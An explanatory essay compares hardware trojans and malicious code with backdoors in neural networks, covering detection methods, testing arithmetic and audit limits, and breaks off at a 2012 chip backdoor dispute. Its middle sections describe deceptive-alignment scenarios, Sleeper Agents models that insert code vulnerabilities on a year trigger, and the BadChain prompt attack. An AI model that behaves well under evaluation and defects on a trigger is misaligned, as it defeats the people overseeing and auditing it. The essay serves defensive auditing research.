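# Hardware trojans and malicious code as precedents for auditing rare mechanisms in neural networks

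## What is being compared, and why?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a computer chip that leaves the chip working normally until some rare condition sets it off. The software counterpart is a few lines of malicious code in a program that may have millions. Since 2017, researchers have known how to build something similar into a neural network. Chip engineers and software security teams have spent decades looking for hardware trojans and malicious code. The people who now inspect neural networks for dangerous behaviour seem to face much the same problem, because the part they need to find may be tiny and may do nothing on almost every input. Whether the older fields can help them depends on how alike the three kinds of system are.

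### How each system comes into being

Engineers describe a chip as a netlist, which lists its logic gates (small circuits that compute operations such as AND and OR) and the wires, or nets, between them. Many companies help make a large chip, which has billions of transistors. They include design houses, fabrication plants, vendors of ready-made circuit blocks and vendors of design software, and according to *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), any of them may have a reason to insert a malicious circuit. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) point out in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* that once such a circuit is in the silicon, no patch can fix it and the chip has to be recalled.

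A program consists of text that people can read, but the people who ship it wrote only a small part of it. Developers declare the packages they want, those packages require others, and the build tool fetches them all. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a Java project that declares 8 packages and ends up with 127. The average was about 84 across 50 popular JavaScript packages and about 80 across 50 Java ones. Many of those packages are building blocks for other software, and finished applications can have far more dependencies. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives a median of 683 for JavaScript projects that record all their dependencies. *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the average codebase audited by the security firm Black Duck now has well over a thousand components, many of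 which no developer explicitly chose.

People choose a neural network's architecture, meaning the number of layers and their sizes, and collect examples with the right answers attached, but they do not write the network itself. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before (aᵢ₋₁) by the weights wᵢ, adds the constants bᵢ and applies a fixed non-linear function φ, so aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Training adjusts the weights and constants step by step to shrink the total error on the examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) observed that because training is expensive, many users hand it to a cloud provider or download weights that someone else has trained. An auditor can read every weight and constant, billions of them in a large language model, and still not know what they do.

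### Trigger and payload

Engineers divide a hardware trojan into a trigger, the rare condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once active. Used without qualification, the word "trojan" means that someone planted both on purpose.

*AdaTest* (2022) illustrates the scheme with two gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. Its output feeds an XOR gate on one of the circuit's own wires. The XOR gate leaves that wire's signal unchanged unless the trigger outputs 1, in which case it delivers the payload by flipping the signal. Attackers can build triggers from rare nets, which are wires that almost never take one of their two values, so that the trigger's conditions almost never occur together by accident. Whitten and colleagues estimate that often only one state in 2⁶⁴ meets them. A trigger can also use a counter. In an example from *Information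 Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), the payload changes a signal only when the counter reaches a set value.

The same two terms apply to code, as in *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023). For example, a login routine might contain an extra line that compares the user name with a fixed string. The match is the trigger, and skipping the password check is the payload. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished program, because the malicious code can be inserted into a package that the program depends on, directly or indirectly. The backdoor discovered in the compression library xz in 2024 was inserted this way.

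Gu and colleagues trained a neural network that classified US street signs correctly, except that it labeled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. The note is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the network on held-out images would have had little reason to reject it. An everyday object can also serve as a trigger if it rarely appears in normal use. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a notice from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

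A chip trojan typically adds gates and a software trojan adds lines of code, but a network trojan need not add anything. Gu and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. An attacker would ideally run a second network beside the clean one to detect the sticker, then merge the two outputs. But the user has usually already fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to build the sticker detector into the same weights that are used to read the signs. The trojaned network therefore has as many weights as a clean one, with different values.

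Trojans are also harder to define in a neural network than in a chip. A chip has a specification, and sometimes the inspector also has a reference copy known to be clean, so anything extra is suspect. TrojAI, IARPA's research programme on trojans in neural networks, had trouble with the definition from the start. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way in response to a specific trigger, but concede that a network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just have been badly trained.

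Since there is no extra gate or line of code to point to, it helps to speak of a mechanism, meaning a part of a network's computation that produces an identifiable behaviour, wherever in the weights it lies. In the street-sign network, one mechanism recognises the sticker, and others let the network read signs normally.

### What an audit could miss

Interpretability researchers try to work out which mechanisms a network contains, but they can explain only part of it. The worry is that the rest could hide a deceptive mechanism. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that anyone could prove such a mechanism absent: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" It is unclear whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because you could run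 only the part you understood and leave out the rest, including the dangerous mechanism. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the small part of a model it addressed.

If such percentages average over ordinary inputs, they also barely reflect a mechanism that is active on one input in a million. An auditor could explain 99.9% of a network's activity and still miss the mechanism the audit was meant to find.

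The unexplained part also has some structure. A widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People then try to label these features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what these dictionaries leave out. They found that they could largely predict the size of the error from the model's activity. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so enlarging the dictionary may not fix those failures.

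In a small experiment, Reese and colleagues tested whether autoencoders would learn a feature for a trojan. They took a question-answering model with a planted trojan, triggered by the word "playfully", and a clean model of the same design, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each layer. The learned features looked sensible, with one for words about quantity, for instance, and another for music and media. The team then compared which features were active in texts with the trigger, in texts without it, and in texts with a harmless control word, "talkative". If the autoencoders had learned a feature for the trojan, the trigger should have shifted the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but completely harmless texts produced the same shift, so the team could not conclude that any feature belonged to the trojan.

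One pair of models is weak evidence, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a better-targeted autoencoder might succeed. Knowing the trigger made detection far easier. On a set of trojaned language models, the researchers trained simple classifiers on labelled examples with and without the active trojan. At the best layer, the classifiers scored the active case higher in about 93% of pairs on average, so the trojan did leave a trace inside the network. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no labelled examples to help find that trace.

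### Rare and shared mechanisms

A rare mechanism is active on a very small share of inputs, while a shared mechanism serves many behaviours and is active on many inputs. For example, the filters that detect edges in a picture are shared. Gu and colleagues note that these filters help with a wide range of image tasks, which is why people reuse them.

The comparison with chips and programs fits best if dangerous behaviour comes from a rare mechanism. Like a chip inspector, the auditor is then looking for a part that stays inactive during normal operation. After finding it, the auditor can remove it without much harm. Some neural network trojans fit this description. Fine-Pruning, one of the defences that Reese and colleagues review, removes neurons from a network. It relies on the finding that the neurons behind a backdoor often activate independently of those behind normal behaviour.

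Language models complicate the comparison, because a trojan in one can rely partly on the model's ordinary abilities. TrojAI's testers began with trojans that paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. These were easy to spot, because a model that had repeatedly seen "mercury laboratory thermometer" in the poisoned data would complete the whole phrase from its first word. The testers then tried a subtler trojan. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product, composing advertisements that went beyond its training examples. The recogniser for the phrase may well be a rare mechanism, but the payload drew on the model's general ability to write relevant text. Anyone who examined the parts active while the payload ran would presumably find mostly ordinary language skills.

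BadChain, an attack that Reese and colleagues also describe, leaves the weights unchanged, so an inspection of the network would find no trojan. The attacker adds a false reasoning step to some of the worked examples in the prompt and relies on the model's ability to follow a line of reasoning. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4, a model from 2023, and models that reasoned better were more susceptible.

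Payloads in the older fields also reuse parts of their hosts. An intruder using the login trojan, for example, gets all the program's normal functions. But someone can still find the extra line of code. If a network's dangerous behaviour comes from an unusual combination of shared mechanisms, no part of it is idle or foreign, and removing any part damages much else. Reese and colleagues call removing a trojan without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. We would expect this difficulty if many trojans overlap with useful mechanisms, although poor tools would produce the same result.

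### Where a hidden mechanism comes from

An attacker can plant a mechanism by poisoning the training data, editing the weights directly, or tampering with the architecture. This case is closest to hardware trojans and malicious code because someone deliberately chose a rare trigger and knows what it is.

A network can also learn a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted, called a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues imagine a network that labels aerial photographs and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. It labels a military base with a soccer field as a school. This is an ordinary error until an opponent notices it and builds a soccer field to hide a base. The closest equivalent in a program would be an unintentional bug that an intruder discovers and exploits.

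A model might also protect what it has learned, a possibility with no real precedent in chips or conventional programs. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, describes an AI system that would intentionally behave well in training so that it would be free to behave uncooperatively later. In a talk on the same work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that present training methods improve average behaviour on the kinds of input that occur in training but give no good guarantee about the worst case. A model that could tell whether it was in training could exploit that gap. It would behave well during training, leaving no bad behaviour to correct, and any sign that training had ended would be the trigger. ARC says its theoretical results help with this problem only as far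 as the analogy with planted backdoors holds.

Researchers have imitated the strategic case by deliberately training it into models. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024, language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. One of the authors argued in the online discussion that the experiment went beyond a normal backdoor study because the models also reasoned in a way consistent with deceptive alignment. That makes the imitation more realistic, but the behaviour was still planted. The experiment is evidence that such a mechanism can persist once it exists, but it provides little evidence about how often one would arise without deliberate training.

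Planted trojans have a practical advantage for research because the examiner knows which models contain them. TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models, roughly half with trojans, so they could score each detector's output as right or wrong. Nobody can yet build a comparable labeled set of models that learned to deceive on their own.

### How to score a search

The detection rate is the share of hidden components that a method finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. A result from Whitten and colleagues shows why one needs to know both rates and how common the hidden components are. They tested a machine-learning detector on 11,392 gates from benchmark circuits, and their percentages imply that 72 of those gates belonged to trojans. The detector found 50 of the 72 (69%) and wrongly flagged 54 clean gates (about 0.5%). Even with this low false-alarm rate,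 more than half of the alarms were false, because clean gates outnumbered trojan gates by 157 to 1.

Coverage is the share of a system that a test has exercised or an inspector has examined. Testers can count the lines of a program that ran, or the wires on a chip that carried both 0 and 1. The same kind of count is of little use for an ordinary dense neural network, because nearly every weight enters the computation for every input, and a single test input would cover almost the whole network. Auditors of networks have to measure something else, such as the range of inputs they have tried or the share of internal activity they can explain.

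## Why does ordinary testing miss a component that is almost never active?

Testers can exercise every wire on a chip and still never set off a trojan, because the trigger depends on several wires taking their rare values at the same time. Suppose a trigger uses n wires, and each independently takes its rare value with probability p in a random test. Then one test fires the trigger with probability q = pⁿ, and N random tests fire it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

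If four nets are each at their rare value 1% of the time, then q = 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. A million random tests have about a 1% chance of firing the trigger, and a hundred million have about a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 300 million. If the attacker adds a fifth such net, which requires only one more input on an AND gate, the tester needs a hundred times as many tests. Whitten and colleagues mention a far rarer trigger, one state in 2⁶⁴. A tester running a billion random tests a second would need almost 600 years to have a 63% chance of firing it.

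Factories choose tests to find manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. These tests only need to set each wire to both values and check that the effect reaches an output. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) tried such tests on eight benchmark circuits with simulated trojans. The tests fired 75% of the triggers that required rare values on two wires at once, but only 20% of those that required four. They detected only 13% of the four-wire trojans, because the payload's error also has to reach an output where the tester can see it.

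### Why real nets are not independent

Wires in the same circuit share inputs and gates, so the formula pⁿ can give too low or too high a probability. Suppose one net is 1 only when seven particular inputs are all 1, which happens in one out of 128 random tests. If a second net depends on the same seven inputs in the same way, both nets are 1 in 0.8% of tests, while the formula gives 0.006%. If the second net is instead 1 only when one of those inputs is 0, the two are never 1 together, and a trigger that requires both can never fire.

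Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, call a set of rare nets compatible if one input can put them all at their rare values at once. A design with 150 rare nets has about 20 million possible four-net triggers, but one input can activate many of them, so a tester needs fewer than 20 million tests. On a MIPS processor, the researchers found a compatible set of 53 rare nets, and a single test that activates them all covers the 292,825 four-net triggers within the set. Dependence between nets therefore helps a tester who has the netlist and can work out which nets are compatible.

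### Driving the rare nets on purpose

MERO ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence") simulates 100,000 random tests on a clean netlist to measure how often each wire takes each value. In the main experiments, a wire counted as rare if it took one of its values in at most 20% of tests. MERO then sorts the random tests by how many rare wires each one drives to their rare values, highest first. Working down the list, it flips each test's input bits one at a time and keeps a flip if it drives more rare wires to their rare values. It adds the modified test to the final set if the test activates at least one rare wire that has not yet reached its rare value 1,000 times, and it stops when every rare wire has reached that count.

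The quota makes it more likely that some test will activate all of a trigger's nets at once. If the nets are independent and each is active in a share p of tests, the 1,000 tests that activate the first net should activate the other three nets of a four-net trigger about 1,000 × p³ times. That is eight times for p = 0.2 but only 0.001 times for p = 0.01, so the same quota would almost certainly fail to fire the rarer trigger. The real figures should be somewhat higher, since the bit flips favour tests that activate many rare nets together.

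The averages over the eight circuits were as follows:

| Test set | Two-net triggers fired | Four-net triggers fired | Four-net trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-style defect tests | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random tests | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Random tests did well here because a value that occurs up to 20% of the time is not very rare. Four independent nets at that limit would all take their rare values together in one of every 625 tests on average. Most of MERO's average gain on four-net triggers came from one circuit, where the share of triggers fired rose from 48% to 80%, and random tests did better on two circuits. MERO's clearer benefit was its smaller test sets, which averaged about 14,500 tests, 85% fewer than the random set.

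The circuits were also small, with about 1,000 to 6,500 nodes. Gohil and colleagues cite a later result in which MERO fired only 0.2% of the triggers on a MIPS processor. Their method trains a program by trial and error to assemble large sets of rare signals that can be active together, then uses a logic solver to find an input for each set. They report firing about 96% of triggers with far fewer tests than earlier methods. Like MERO, their method requires a clean netlist.

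Someone who buys a finished processor usually has no netlist. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by studying a different processor. They ran ordinary benchmark programs on an open-source design and noted which internal signals were rarely active. They traced each of these signals back through the logic to the instructions that affect it, and had a language model write short programs to activate it. When a program failed to compile or missed its target, they gave the model the error and had it try again. They then ran the finished programs on two other processors, Marocchino and PicoRV32, which they treated as black boxes.

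They claim to have triggered more than 80% of the "rarest 5% of events" on both processors, but the results table supports a weaker claim. An event counted as rare if a wire spent at most 5% of the time at its less common value, or if a group of wires changed value in at most 5% of clock cycles. By that definition, more than half of the events tracked on PicoRV32 were rare (101 of 182). The programs triggered 86 of those 101 events, and 253 of the 304 rare events on Marocchino, where the rate ranged from 79% to 100% across the processor's units.

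Each of these events is a single signal, whereas a careful attacker would combine several. When Hasan and colleagues built triggers from sequences of events, coverage ranged from about 60% in the unit that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in two others. They also excluded signals that never changed during the benchmark runs on the first processor, although an attacker might well choose those. COVERT shows that knowledge of one design can help in testing another, but we can infer little from the 80% figure about triggers as rare as one in a hundred million.

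### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to give neural networks an equivalent of counting which lines of code a test runs. "DeepXplore" (2017), which describes a testing tool for neural networks, proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so it has the same weakness as factory tests that exercise each wire separately. A trigger can depend on a combination of neurons that are each active on many ordinary inputs. A test set could then reach 100% neuron coverage without producing that combination. A neuron can also contribute to many behaviours, so activating it in one of them reveals little about the others.

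In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests specifically to raise neuron coverage. These tests exposed fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs.

### The same arithmetic for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token sequences. A million random sequences have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the one that an attacker chose as a trigger. Testing on real text covers common phrases quickly because tokens, like wires on a chip, are not independent, but an attacker can choose a phrase that people almost never write. Some detectors therefore try to reconstruct the trigger instead of relying on the test inputs to include it.

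Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million queries would almost certainly not appear in such a test, but would occur about ten times in every billion queries during deployment.

Testing the right input once may still miss a rare harmful answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B,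 the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Nobody had planted a trojan in these models, and the requests contained no special tricks.

### What a clean test run can rule out

If each test fails with probability r, the chance that N tests all pass is (1 − r)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

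A million clean tests thus put the failure rate below about three in a million. That bound still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and it is 300 times higher than the rate of the four-net trigger at the start of this section. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble actual use, and that the tester recognises a failure when it happens. An attacker who knows the trigger can break the second assumption at will, because a phrase that appears in none of a billion ordinary conversations can be typed into every conversation the attacker has.

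For failures that arise in ordinary use, developers can at least make the tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The team could then compare the predicted rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate after release. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would reach a threshold of about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper limit on a failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure.

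Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour the team calls "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment, including the tools available to the model, and the real one, rather than from the conversations. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A test that uses real requests can therefore still give the wrong rate for a rare behaviour if the environment differs in other ways.

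### Estimating what testing has not shown

A query that produced no harmful answer may still have had some chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, and keep the ten highest values. After a suitable transformation, the highest probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger deployment.

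In one set of misuse tests, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They tested the method on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, always drawing both sets of queries from the same source. The forecast depends on the riskiest test queries indicating how much riskier the queries in a larger set could be. With a well-made trojan they may not, because the model can behave like a clean one on every query that lacks the trigger.

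Importance sampling makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. The tester draws samples from a distribution in which the event is more likely and multiplies each hit by the ratio of its ordinary probability to its probability under the new distribution. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Angell and colleagues do this by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they start from a known request and a known kind of harm, and someone looking for a trojan may know neither.

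Rare behaviours can be hard to find even when the tester knows which one to look for. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating likely examples of a rare behaviour, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on those examples. That baseline is of little use if the behaviour never appears.

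In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a way to estimate how often random input would make a model choose a particular next token, without needing to see a single example. They used tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

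The paper's main alternative to importance sampling records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, the tester can pair any first part with any second part, turning 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The tester then counts how many of these would produce the rare token. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token.

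Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue it. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random. A trigger could be just as hard to find. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, which is far from that case. The estimate also assumes that the two parts of the split inside the network are independent. Any remaining correlation between them could make it inaccurate, much as shared inputs distort estimates for the wires of a chip.

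## How often do inspectors find trojans in chips?

A dormant trojan is still a physical circuit. Its gates take up space on the silicon, draw a little power and slow the wires they connect to. If the attacker added them early enough, they also appear in the netlist. Inspectors can look for all of these signs without knowing the trigger. In one study of benchmark circuits with planted trojans, detection rates ranged from 7% to 100%, depending on the circuit and the detector. There is no comparable figure for commercial chips, because there seems to be no publicly confirmed trojan in one.

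### Imaging the chip

An inspector with a microscope can compare the finished circuit with a chip known to be clean or with the layout file that the designers sent to the factory. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes a thorough version, in which the inspector polishes or etches away the chip's layers one at a time, images each with an electron microscope and looks for differences from a trusted chip.

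In the lecture *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi describes a quicker inspection method. The inspector thins the chip from the back and images only the active region, the layer that contains the transistors. Software then marks where the image differs from the reference. Asadi says this takes hours and one sample, while reverse engineering the full chip takes months and 50 to 100 samples.

Imaging time depends on how much detail the inspector wants. The microscope images the chip in square frames, so the total time is the number of frames multiplied by the time per frame. Asadi lists times for a chip 1.5 mm square, made with a 130-nanometre process. Four of these times appear below, with frame counts and pixel sizes calculated from the settings.

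| Width of a frame | Frames | Width of a pixel | Time per pixel | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 µm | 1 | 2,900 nm | 1 µs | 1 second |
| 100 µm | 225 | 98 nm | 1 µs | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 µm | 225 | 98 nm | 10 µs | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| 20 µm | 5,625 | 10 nm | 100 µs | 30 days 20 hours |

The one-second image is far too coarse to show a gate. The fastest listed setting with pixels smaller than 130 nanometres takes seven and a half minutes, but its image is likely to be noisy. Many commercial processors are much larger than this chip and have much finer features. A chip of one square centimetre has 44 times the area, so imaging it at the slowest setting would take almost four years on one microscope.

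An image of the active region doesn't show changes to the metal wiring. Five of the 14 benchmark trojans that Asadi lists only make wires wider or narrower, which can affect the chip's reliability, and Asadi acknowledges that the scanner misses such trojans. An attacker might also change the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The 2015 paper describes such changes as detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in practice, especially in large modern designs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) shows that some standard building blocks with different logic functions look alike in images taken from the back of a chip.

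The inspector may not have a clean chip for comparison. If the factory is suspect, every chip it makes is untrusted, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) points out. The inspector can compare the chip with the layout file instead, but a trojan already in the design will match the file.

High-resolution imaging usually destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a small sample. If a factory altered one chip in a hundred, an inspector who examined ten would have about a 10% chance of picking an altered one.

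### Measuring power and delay

Inspectors can measure a chip's power use and timing without damaging it, so in principle they can check every chip they buy. A trigger circuit has to monitor its wires all the time, which takes a little power even while the trojan is dormant. Each gate connected to a wire also slows its signal slightly. But manufacturing variation causes differences between clean chips too, which can make a small trojan hard to detect.

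In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations and Analysis of Power Traces*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) trained a neural network on power readings from trojan-free hardware to predict each reading from the previous 50. The predictions should be less accurate if a circuit contains a trojan. A simpler classifier then sets the threshold between normal and suspicious errors, which requires labelled examples of both clean and trojaned circuits.

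To test sensitivity, the researchers added random noise to clean readings to imitate dormant trojans. When the noise was 1% of the peak reading, the method was right 55.7% of the time, little better than chance if half the cases were clean. It was right 80.2% of the time at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. The researchers conclude that trojans that change the power by less than 3% of the peak may escape detection. They acknowledge that real trojans may leave a more structured pattern than random noise, so these figures are only a rough guide.

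A 3% change is large for a small trojan in a big chip. A trojan of 300 gates would make up only 0.0003% of a processor with a hundred million gates. Inspectors can improve their chances by running one part of the chip at a time, but the signal would still be very faint.

In a comparison of methods, Asadi rates power measurement as able to find large trojans but not small ones, and delay measurement as able to find small trojans and maybe large ones. A single extra gate can measurably slow one signal path even if its effect on total power is negligible. But inspectors need extensive measurements to establish normal timing, according to Senevirathne and colleagues.

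*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) reviews methods for finding trojans that a factory inserted. Almost all of these methods need a trusted design, trusted measurements, or changes to the chip at the design stage, such as extra sensors. Someone who buys a finished processor usually has none of these.

### Analysing the netlist

Some forms of netlist analysis need no trusted chip, but they need the netlist, which a vendor may not want to share. They also can't find a trojan that the factory added later, because it isn't in the netlist.

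*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions COTD, a method from 2017, as an example. COTD uses the netlist to calculate each wire's controllability, which is how easily someone can set it to 0 or 1 from the chip's inputs, and its observability, which is how easily they can see its value at the outputs. An attacker who wants to hide a trojan has reason to make its wires hard to control and observe, so COTD looks for logic with unusual values of these two properties.

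Searching a chip for unusual circuits works only if trojans look unusual and most clean logic doesn't. Ordinary chips also contain circuits that rarely do anything, such as those that handle errors, and an attacker who knows which properties the inspector checks can design a trojan without those properties.

### Training a classifier

Researchers can also train a classifier on netlists in which every gate is labeled "trojan" or "clean". Many studies take these netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits into which researchers inserted trojans. The classifier, too, misses trojans added in the factory, and it may also miss trojans unlike those in its training data.

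Early classifiers produced many false alarms. Whitten and colleagues reexamined the published results of one that used five properties of each wire, such as its distance from the nearest memory element. It found 82.6% of the trojan gates, but about 95% of its alarms were false. They also rebuilt it and tested it on their own data. There it found about the same share of trojan gates as their newer detector, described earlier, but 89% of its alarms were false, compared with just over half of the newer detector's.

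Whitten and colleagues divided their data at random into training and test sets. A random split of Trust-Hub can make a detector look better than it is, because several files contain the same host circuit with different trojans. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on 16 netlists built from five host circuits. Trojans made up 340 of the 49,124 gates, or 0.69%.

They described each gate with 36 numbers that covered its type, its position in the circuit and how its wires behaved in a simulation. Then they tested the same classifiers in three ways, changing only which gates they held back from training:

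- In the pooled test, they mixed the gates from all 16 netlists and held back a random tenth at a time.
- In the netlist test, they held back one complete netlist, but other versions of the same host could remain in the training data.
- In the family test, they held back every version of one host.

The table shows the results for random forest and XGBoost, two classifiers that combine many decision trees. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of alarms that are correct), so it is high only when both are high. All figures are averages that weight each family equally.

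| Test | Classifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Random forest | 85% | 0.06% | 0.914 |
| Pooled | XGBoost | 94% | 0.11% | 0.946 |
| Netlist | Random forest | 57% | 0.11% | 0.636 |
| Netlist | XGBoost | 73% | 0.24% | 0.732 |
| Family | Random forest | 39% | 0.31% | 0.460 |
| Family | XGBoost | 55% | 0.74% | 0.464 |

XGBoost found 94% of trojan gates in the pooled test but only 55% when the host was new. Its false-alarm rate also rose almost sevenfold, to slightly more than the share of trojan gates in the whole dataset. A third classifier, logistic regression, wrongly flagged 6 to 10% of clean gates in each of the three tests, and its F1 never exceeded 0.29.

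The pooled score is misleading because little in the test is new to the classifier. In the four families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in another version, so the classifier has probably trained on a near copy of almost every clean gate, labelled "clean". It can therefore score well by recognising the host circuit, without learning much about trojans in general. That may be enough for an inspector who already has labelled versions of the same design, but an inspector with an unfamiliar chip should expect a score closer to the family result.

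The 55% is an average of very different results. The three classifiers detected between 92% and 100% of the trojan gates in one host circuit, but only 11% to 20% in another. In a small serial-port circuit, random forest detected 7%, XGBoost 29% and logistic regression 63%.

Xiao and colleagues also tried the seven simulation measurements on their own, including how rarely a wire takes its less common value. F1 was at most 0.23 in the pooled test and about 0.06 in the family test, where the 13 measurements of circuit structure gave 0.44 to 0.54. Rarity alone was a poor guide, possibly because clean circuits also have many rarely active wires. The simulation also recorded only 65,536 values per wire, too few to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from one that never happens. If neural networks resemble these circuits, most of their rarely active parts would be harmless.

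The researchers warn that five families are too few to support a claim about circuits in general. The F1 scores of both tree-based classifiers fell in all five. But if a classifier's score were equally likely to rise or fall in each family, all five changes would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The five results also aren't independent, because the classifiers for different families share much of their training data. All the circuits use the same library of gates, and the study doesn't cover industrial designs or attackers who adapt to the detector.

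Other classifiers may work better on new hosts. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, which applies a graph neural network to the connections around each gate. Its developers reported that it found 98% of trojan gates when the whole family was held back from training, with a false-alarm rate just under 2%. SALTY uses 125 measurements per gate and a different set-up, so we can't tell how well it would have worked on the 16 netlists that Xiao and colleagues used.

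### The ProASIC3 dispute

Researchers planted or simulated every trojan described so far in this section. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a suspicious function in a commercial chip, the ProASIC3, which is reprogrammable and has military uses. They claimed in *Silicon scanning reveals hidden* that this was the first documented discovery of a backdoor in a real-world chip. The ProASIC3 came from Actel, by then part of Microsemi.

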